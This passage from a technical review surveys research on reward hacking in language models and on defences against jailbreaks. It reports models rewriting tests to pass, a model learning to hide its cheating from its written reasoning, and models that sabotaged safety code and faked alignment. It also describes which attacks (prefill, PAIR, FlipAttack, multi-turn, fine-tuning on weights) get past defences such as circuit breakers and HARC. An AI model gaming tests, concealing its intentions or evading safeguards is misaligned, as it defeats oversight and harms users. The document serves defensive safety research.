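A developer can also penalise cheating directly. In Khalifa's puzzles, a correct answer earned 1, a failed one earned 0, and one that passed by cheating earned 1 − p, with values of p up to 0.75. Larger penalties reduced cheating on the programming problems too. On HumanEval, 38% of passing solutions cheated without the penalty and 15% with the largest one. On a set of problems from the website LeetCode, the share dropped from 14% to 3%. These falls score 0.61 and 0.79 on the transfer scale used earlier.

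This result is encouraging because the penalty applied to one kind of exploit and also reduced another. But the experiment compares models trained with and without the penalty, so it shows that a penalty can limit the spread of cheating as a model learns, not that it would stop a model that already cheats. On the puzzles themselves, deleting the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked at least as well as the penalty. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the highest rate of any method.

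Wu and Tang based their penalty on the model's activations. They computed a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences unrelated to coding, such as one about closing support tickets without fixing the problem and one about fixing it. During training, they reduced the reward for attempts with a strong signal along this direction. With this penalty, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests on 24.9% of problems instead of 99.9%. Removing the signal while the model generated its attempts, without changing the reward, left the rate at 72.3%. A penalty based on another language model's judgement reduced the rate to 31.6%, so much of the benefit seems to come from penalising cheating, however the developer detects it.

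The effect of a penalty on a model depends on what triggers it. If the trigger is a bad outcome, such as a suspended account, an exploit that avoids that outcome goes unpenalised, however large the penalty. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for such outcomes by up to 20. This delayed the model's first successful exploit but barely reduced how many of the known loopholes it eventually found.

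The same applies to exploits that escape detection. If a developer detects an exploit with probability d, it earns on average

1 − d × p

With p = 0.75, an exploit that she always detects earns 0.25, and one that she detects a fifth of the time earns 0.85. Training will then favour the exploit she detects less often, if the model ever tries it. In Khalifa's puzzles, comparing the files before and after detects every change to the checker or the target, which leaves the model few ways to hide an exploit. But it wouldn't detect a program that contained the expected answers.

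The risk is greater when the penalty depends on what a model writes about its plans. Khalifa and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in which a reasoning model at first exploited its tests openly. When training also penalised reasoning that revealed this, the model still cheated at a high rate but learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning, which made the cheating harder to see.

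Even without such a penalty, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal an exploit. In Thaman's benchmark, 28% of the runs with an exploit by models that showed their reasoning contained no explicit rationale for it. Asking the model is even less reliable, since the model in Liu's study flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found.

A penalty on activations might have a similar flaw, because a model could learn to cheat with a weaker shortcut signal. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed in training, but they checked this in models trained without the penalty. They measured cheating by whether the model had rewritten the tests, so the fall to 24.9% reflects less test rewriting, not just a weaker signal. The model could still have switched to another exploit that this measure would miss. To detect that, a developer needs a measure of cheating that the penalty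 didn't use, and preferably tasks with different loopholes.

### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking can also lead to harm unrelated to rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. In other settings, these models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code meant for safety research and pretended to be aligned. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made them behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted when they acted as agents.

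One remedy that worked was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to wider misalignment. A model probably learns to be the kind of assistant that breaks rules only when its cheating goes against its instructions. Similarly, training on insecure code does less harm when the examples present the code as teaching material.

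Khalifa and colleagues tried a version meant to stop the cheating itself. They told the model to exploit the loophole during training and left the instruction out at test time, which nearly eliminated cheating. The model solved fewer puzzles honestly early in training, and its honest success only partly recovered. Telling the model not to change the tests also reduced cheating, but honest success suffered more, settling near 40% with a mild warning and falling to zero with a strict one. With reward penalties, honest performance kept improving.

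A model trained with inoculation has still learned the exploit, and the absence of the training instruction is what keeps the model from using it. A user might unintentionally write a prompt that resembles that instruction, for example by saying that only the final score matters. Before relying on inoculation, a developer should test the model on prompts that partly resemble the instruction and on tasks where cheating would take a different form.

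## Can a fix cover routes nobody has found yet?

A developer can't test a fix on an attack that nobody has invented, but she can expect the fix to work if it acts on something that any attack would have to use or overcome. Researchers have tried to guard a stage that every harmful answer passes through, to train models against disturbances to their activations rather than against particular prompts, and to give models several ways to refuse.

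### Interrupting the harmful answer

A jailbreak of any kind succeeds only if the model writes the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that the internal states that produce such an answer don't depend on which attack was used. Their method, *circuit breakers*, changes those states so that they no longer lead to the answer.

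Training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, so that the model's refusal training doesn't interfere. The other contains ordinary conversations. At chosen layers, the researchers compare the activations of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original:

loss = c₁ × max(0, cos(new, original)) on harmful text + c₂ × |new − original| on ordinary text

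The first term reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the original one. For example, if the original activation on a harmful answer was (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) would bring the term to zero. A model that begins a harmful answer should then break off or lapse into nonsense. The second term penalises any change on ordinary text.

Zou and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on plain harmful requests and nine attacks, none of which they had used in training. Their method cut average attack success from 38.1% to 3.8%, and prefill attack success from 84.9% to 3.3%. They had used some existing attack prompts to choose the method's settings, so the attacks weren't entirely new to the project.

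A comparison on Mistral 7B suggests that blocking the harmful answer itself covers more routes than training against one attack. Against R2D2, the model trained against GCG suffixes, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time, but PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time and prefill attacks 46.9%. Against the model with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded slightly more often, at 11.2%, but PAIR succeeded only 23.3% of the time and prefill attacks 4.9%.

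The method covers new ways of asking better than new kinds of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harmful content at a time, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the one used in training. The states behind harmful answers therefore seem to vary by subject.

Much of the benefit may come from the stage at which a fix acts, rather than what it does there. The researchers also trained a small classifier to read the original model's activations as it answered and to stop it when they looked harmful. Over five tests on Llama 3, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with this classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers, compared with 32.6% against the original model. Each fix raised refusals of ordinary requests from 2.2% to 6.2%. But the attacks were not designed to evade the classifier, so the 6.8% figure probably understates how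 easily it can be fooled.

### Tying recognition of harm to refusal

*HARC* acts earlier, on the link between recognising harm and refusing. It computes a harm direction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and another pair from the first 32 tokens of the answer. The second pair is there for attacks that hide the harm until the model starts writing. On a harmful training prompt, the method penalises weak signals:

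penalty = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refusal)

Here p is the cosine similarity between an activation and the direction. If p_harm is 0.6 and p_refusal is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, and only a stronger refusal signal can reduce it. On harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive value of either signal. It also trains the model on written refusals and keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

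The penalty is a sum of two terms, so training could satisfy it by raising each signal without making one depend on the other. After training, the two directions were more alike in the trained layers and the layers after them. This suggests the signals may be linked, but a better test would be to raise only the harm signal in the trained model and check whether the refusal signal also rises.

The training data contained none of the four attacks in the table. The scores are a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they aren't the share of attacks that succeed. A score of 0.25 could mean that every answer was rated 2, or that a quarter were rated 5 and the rest 1.

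| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | Qwen 2.5 7B, original | Qwen 2.5 7B, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by other models (PAIR) | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Request hidden in code | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Mean | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

A general increase in refusal can't explain these falls, because refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous also went down, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. Ordinary training on refusals accounted for part of the improvement. On three of the attacks, the same training without the two coupling penalties reduced Llama's mean score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the penalties reduced it to 0.120.

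Circuit breakers did almost as well as HARC on Llama in these tests, with a mean of 0.120 over the four attacks. On Qwen their mean was 0.509, even after the researchers trained for longer and tried different layers. If a method guards a particular stage in one model, researchers may need to locate that stage again before using the method on another model.

HARC is less effective against the code-based attack, which leaves both signals so weak at the end of the prompt that training has little to strengthen. The same limit appeared in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where HARC brought the other three attacks below 0.01 but reduced the code-based attack only from 0.688 to 0.242.

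Adding a second fix didn't reliably help. The researchers followed HARC with preference training, in which a model learns to favour safe answers over unsafe ones. The code-based attack's score fell to 0.060 in Llama and 0.190 in Qwen, but in Qwen the score for PAIR rose from 0.140 to 0.350 and the score for persuasion rose from 0.040 to 0.270.

### Training against disturbances inside the model

*Latent adversarial training* needs no example of a jailbreak. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into early layers f and later layers g, and add a disturbance δ between them. Training solves

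minimise, over the weights, the sum over examples of: max loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε

For each input, an optimiser looks for the disturbance, within a set size limit, that most increases the model's error. The model then learns to give the correct output despite that disturbance, and the process repeats.

Wide coverage is plausible because an input can affect later layers only through the activations it produces. Suppose the limit on disturbances, ε, is 1, and an unknown attack moves the activation for a training example by 0.8. The worst disturbance within the limit does at least as much damage as the attack, so a model that withstands the worst one also withstands the attack.

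This argument has gaps. The optimiser may miss the worst disturbance, and an attack may move the activation by 3 when the limit is 0.8. Many jailbreaks add whole paragraphs, so they create new activations as well as shifting existing ones. No input could produce some of the disturbances within the limit, so the model may lose some performance by learning to resist attacks that can't happen.

Casper and colleagues' results were strongest for images. They tested a classifier on 18 types of attack absent from training and measured the full range of trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Latent training improved this trade-off 68% more than training on disturbed images did. Most versions trained on disturbed images became more vulnerable to the new attacks. For a text classifier, the advantage of latent training was only about 1%.

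Casper and colleagues planted trojans in Llama 2 7B but didn't test jailbreaks. A trojan is a hidden association that makes a model produce a set output when a trigger word appears in its input. With one dataset, latent training removed the trojans better than training on disturbed embeddings did, but with another it did worse. The results also depended on which layer the researchers disturbed. Some settings strengthened the trojans, so a fix meant for unknown failures can make one of them worse without the developer noticing.

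Later work aimed the disturbances at specific harmful outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues developed this version for language models, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) calls it the targeted version. In Coalson and Hong's comparison of defences, six attacks on five models succeeded 2.1% of the time on average against it, so the method does help against jailbreaks that weren't used in training.

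*Refusal-feature adversarial training*, by Yu and colleagues, uses a disturbance already known to matter instead of searching for one. It removes the refusal direction while the model reads harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. This takes much less computation than latent adversarial training, which needs about 11 passes through the model for each update. Coalson and Hong couldn't reliably reproduce the published results, so they tested a related method called DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens and also trains on prefilled answers. Attacks against DeepRefusal succeeded 3.25% of the time on average.

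### Building several ways to refuse

A lock that stays shut in a power cut is *fail-closed*. Coalson and Hong want refusal to work like this, so that an attack that suppresses one refusal signal leaves others able to stop the answer. Models already have some natural redundancy, but removing a single direction often defeats refusal anyway. Their method therefore makes the model learn new ways to refuse:

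1. Search the current model for a direction that controls refusal, using the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Add it to a list, and remove every direction on the list from the activations at all layers and tokens.
3. With those directions removed, train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts. On 4,700 harmless prompts, remove nothing and keep the answers close to those of the original model.
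4. Repeat for ten rounds, then keep the version with the lowest attack success on a separate set of prompts.

Suppose an activation is (4, 7, 2) and the first two refusal directions lie along the first two coordinates. Removing them leaves (0, 0, 2), so the model has to learn to refuse using the third coordinate. The removal stops after training, and the model can then use all three coordinates.

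Coalson and Hong checked the result in Llama 3 8B by removing all ten directions at once. Harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%, but they rose to 97% in a version whose training had removed just the latest direction in each round. Both versions had learned several directions that could cause refusals, so the difference clearly came from removing the directions together during training.

But the 1% comes from a test very close to the training, in which the model had practised refusing without those directions. A harder test searches the finished model for a new refusal direction and removes it. In Llama 3 8B, this raised harmful answers to 17%, compared with 93% in the original model. In the three other models tested this way, the figure was 1.5% or less. So Llama 3 still relied partly on a single direction, though far less than before.

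### How many of the ten directions matter?

Only the first five directions were clearly active when Llama 3 processed harmful prompts. The other five had a cosine similarity of about zero with the activations. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds of training produced non-linear forms of refusal that a search for directions can't find.

A simpler possibility is that the later directions mostly repeated the earlier ones. The method accepts a direction of length 1 even if its new part has a length of only 0.00001. The researchers then measured the activity of only that new part, so a near-duplicate could look inactive.

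Other results suggest that a few of the directions account for most of the effect. When Coalson and Hong added them one at a time on harmless requests, five reduced compliance below 80% and three reduced it below 10%. In another analysis, eight were reliably more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but a reliable difference can still be very small. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success stopped falling after the seventh round.

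### Comparing redundancy with latent training

Attacks on the fail-closed models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% for models trained with latent adversarial training. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The fail-closed models had a clearer advantage in usefulness, answering 88.5% of harmless prompts compared with 77.6%.

That p-value reflects uncertainty about which requests the researchers sampled, not about how either method would do against a seventh attack. The researchers also used prompts from five of the six attacks, all except GCG, to choose the final version of each fail-closed model. GCG is therefore the best guide to an unseen attack. Averaged over the five models, GCG's success rate fell from 44.2% to 1.7% in the fail-closed versions and to 2.0% after latent training.

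One attack, FlipAttack, still succeeded 21.5% of the time on the fail-closed Gemma 2 9B, down from 82%. It succeeded only 3% of the time on the even larger Qwen 14B, which counts against Coalson and Hong's suggestion that a larger model may be better at unscrambling the request's word order. The weakness was also avoidable in Gemma, since latent training and DeepRefusal both reduced FlipAttack's success there to zero.

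Removing a newly found refusal direction from the fail-closed Gemma 2 9B produced no harmful answers, so a model's resistance to losing a direction doesn't guarantee that it will resist a prompt. Llama 3 8B showed the reverse after latent training. It gave harmful answers to 51.5% of requests when the researchers removed its refusal direction, yet the six attacks succeeded only 2% of the time on average. A model can apparently resist many prompts while depending heavily on one direction, perhaps because those prompts no longer suppress that direction enough.

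### A detector that every refusal depends on

Several refusal directions offer little protection if they all depend on the same judgement of harm. Suppose an attack hides the harm completely with probability q, and otherwise defeats each of n refusal signals independently with probability p. It succeeds with probability

q + (1 − q)pⁿ

If q is 10% and p is 50%, the attack has a 55% chance of success against one refusal signal, 12.8% against five, and 10.1% against ten. Adding more signals can't bring the chance below 10%.

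Coalson and Hong's measurements are compatible with such a shared detector, since signals that weaken together may have a common source. In Llama 3, jailbreaks weakened all five active directions. GCG reduced each by 10% to 15%, while AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. The researchers stress that no attack silenced all five, and a fail-closed design needs at least one to stay active.

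FlipAttack may be one such case. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to recover from harmful openings, it weakened the refusal signal by 96.4%. Restoring the signal cut the attack's success rate from 82% to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. FlipAttack therefore seems to work at or before the refusal signal in that version. If it works by preventing the model from recognising harm, it could weaken several refusal signals at once in the fail-closed version too.

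The PAIR results count against the objection. According to *HARC*, PAIR lowers the harm signal, so redundant refusals should do little to stop it if they all share one harm detector. Yet PAIR succeeded no more than 4% of the time on any of the five fail-closed models. Coalson and Hong suggest that learning more refusal features broadens what a model treats as harmful. This is plausible because some of the removed directions may have carried information about harm as well as refusal, in which case the model would have had to learn new ways of recognising harm.

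Researchers could test this by removing the harm direction at the end of the request and seeing whether the fail-closed model still refuses. If it does, training has probably added a second way to recognise harm. If it stops refusing, the redundancy is only in the later stages.

### One stage, one point of failure

A stage that every route passes through is a good place for a fix, but an attacker who controls that stage may not need to control anything else. For instance, someone with access to the model's weights could undo HARC by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples. The paper attributes this to how little of the model HARC changes, which is also why the method does so little damage to ordinary abilities.

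An attacker limited to prompts has a harder task. To get past circuit breakers, she has to find internal states that still produce the harmful content but differ enough from the ones the training disrupted. Zou and colleagues tested something close to this with an attack that optimises the input embeddings directly, so it can use inputs that no text would produce. On Llama 3, circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate from 80.4% to 9.6%, which was still higher than that of any other attack in their test.

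A developer can also combine fixes that act at different stages. Fail-closed training gives a model extra ways to refuse, while circuit breakers interrupt its answer. On Llama 3 8B, prefill attacks succeeded between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time against the fail-closed model, but only 3.3% of the time against circuit breakers. PAIR, which disguises the request, fell from 18.5% to 1.5% with fail-closed training and from 18.7% to 7.5% with circuit breakers. The fixes were tested in separate studies with different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fail-closed training helps more against disguised requests and circuit breakers help more once the model has begun to comply.

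Using fail-closed training and circuit breakers together might cover more routes than either alone, but a developer would have to test the combination. Preference training weakened HARC's protection against three attacks in Qwen, and circuit breakers could similarly disturb the refusal signals that fail-closed training built.

### Attackers who know about the fix

The hardest test of a fix for unknown routes is an attacker who knows how it works. Three of Coalson and Hong's six attacks could adapt to each trained model, but none of the three was designed to suppress several refusal directions together. *HARC* reports no tests by attackers who knew which directions it had tied together, and says such tests are needed before making strong claims about deployment.

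An attacker may not need that knowledge if the fix doesn't cover a whole type of conversation. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to exchanges with a single request. *HARC* cites two papers from 2025 in which attacks spread over several turns got past strong defences that edit a model's internal representations. Each step of such an attack can look harmless, and the model may already have agreed to several steps when the harmful one arrives.

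Attackers can also make up for a lack of knowledge by trying many times. Coalson and Hong tested an attack that makes random changes to spelling and capitalisation until one version works. With up to 7,200 tries per request, it succeeded on 14% of requests to the fail-closed Llama 2, compared with 98% for the original. That is a large improvement, but the same model's average attack success rate in the main comparison was only 1%. Redundancy gave no extra protection over other defences on Gemma 2 2B, where the attack succeeded on 12% of requests to the fail-closed model, compared with 10% for latent training and 8% for DeepRefusal.

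Reports of the success rate should therefore include the number of tries. In Llama 2, the rate rose from 8.4% after 1,200 tries to 13.9% after 6,000, and hardly moved after that. This suggests that trying more random changes would add little, but a different kind of search might find more. Developers could give outside testers the trained model and a full description of the fix, let them design attacks on its mechanism, and report how the success rate grows with effort. If the rate is still rising when the testers stop, the last figure is only a lower bound on what a more persistent attacker could achieve.
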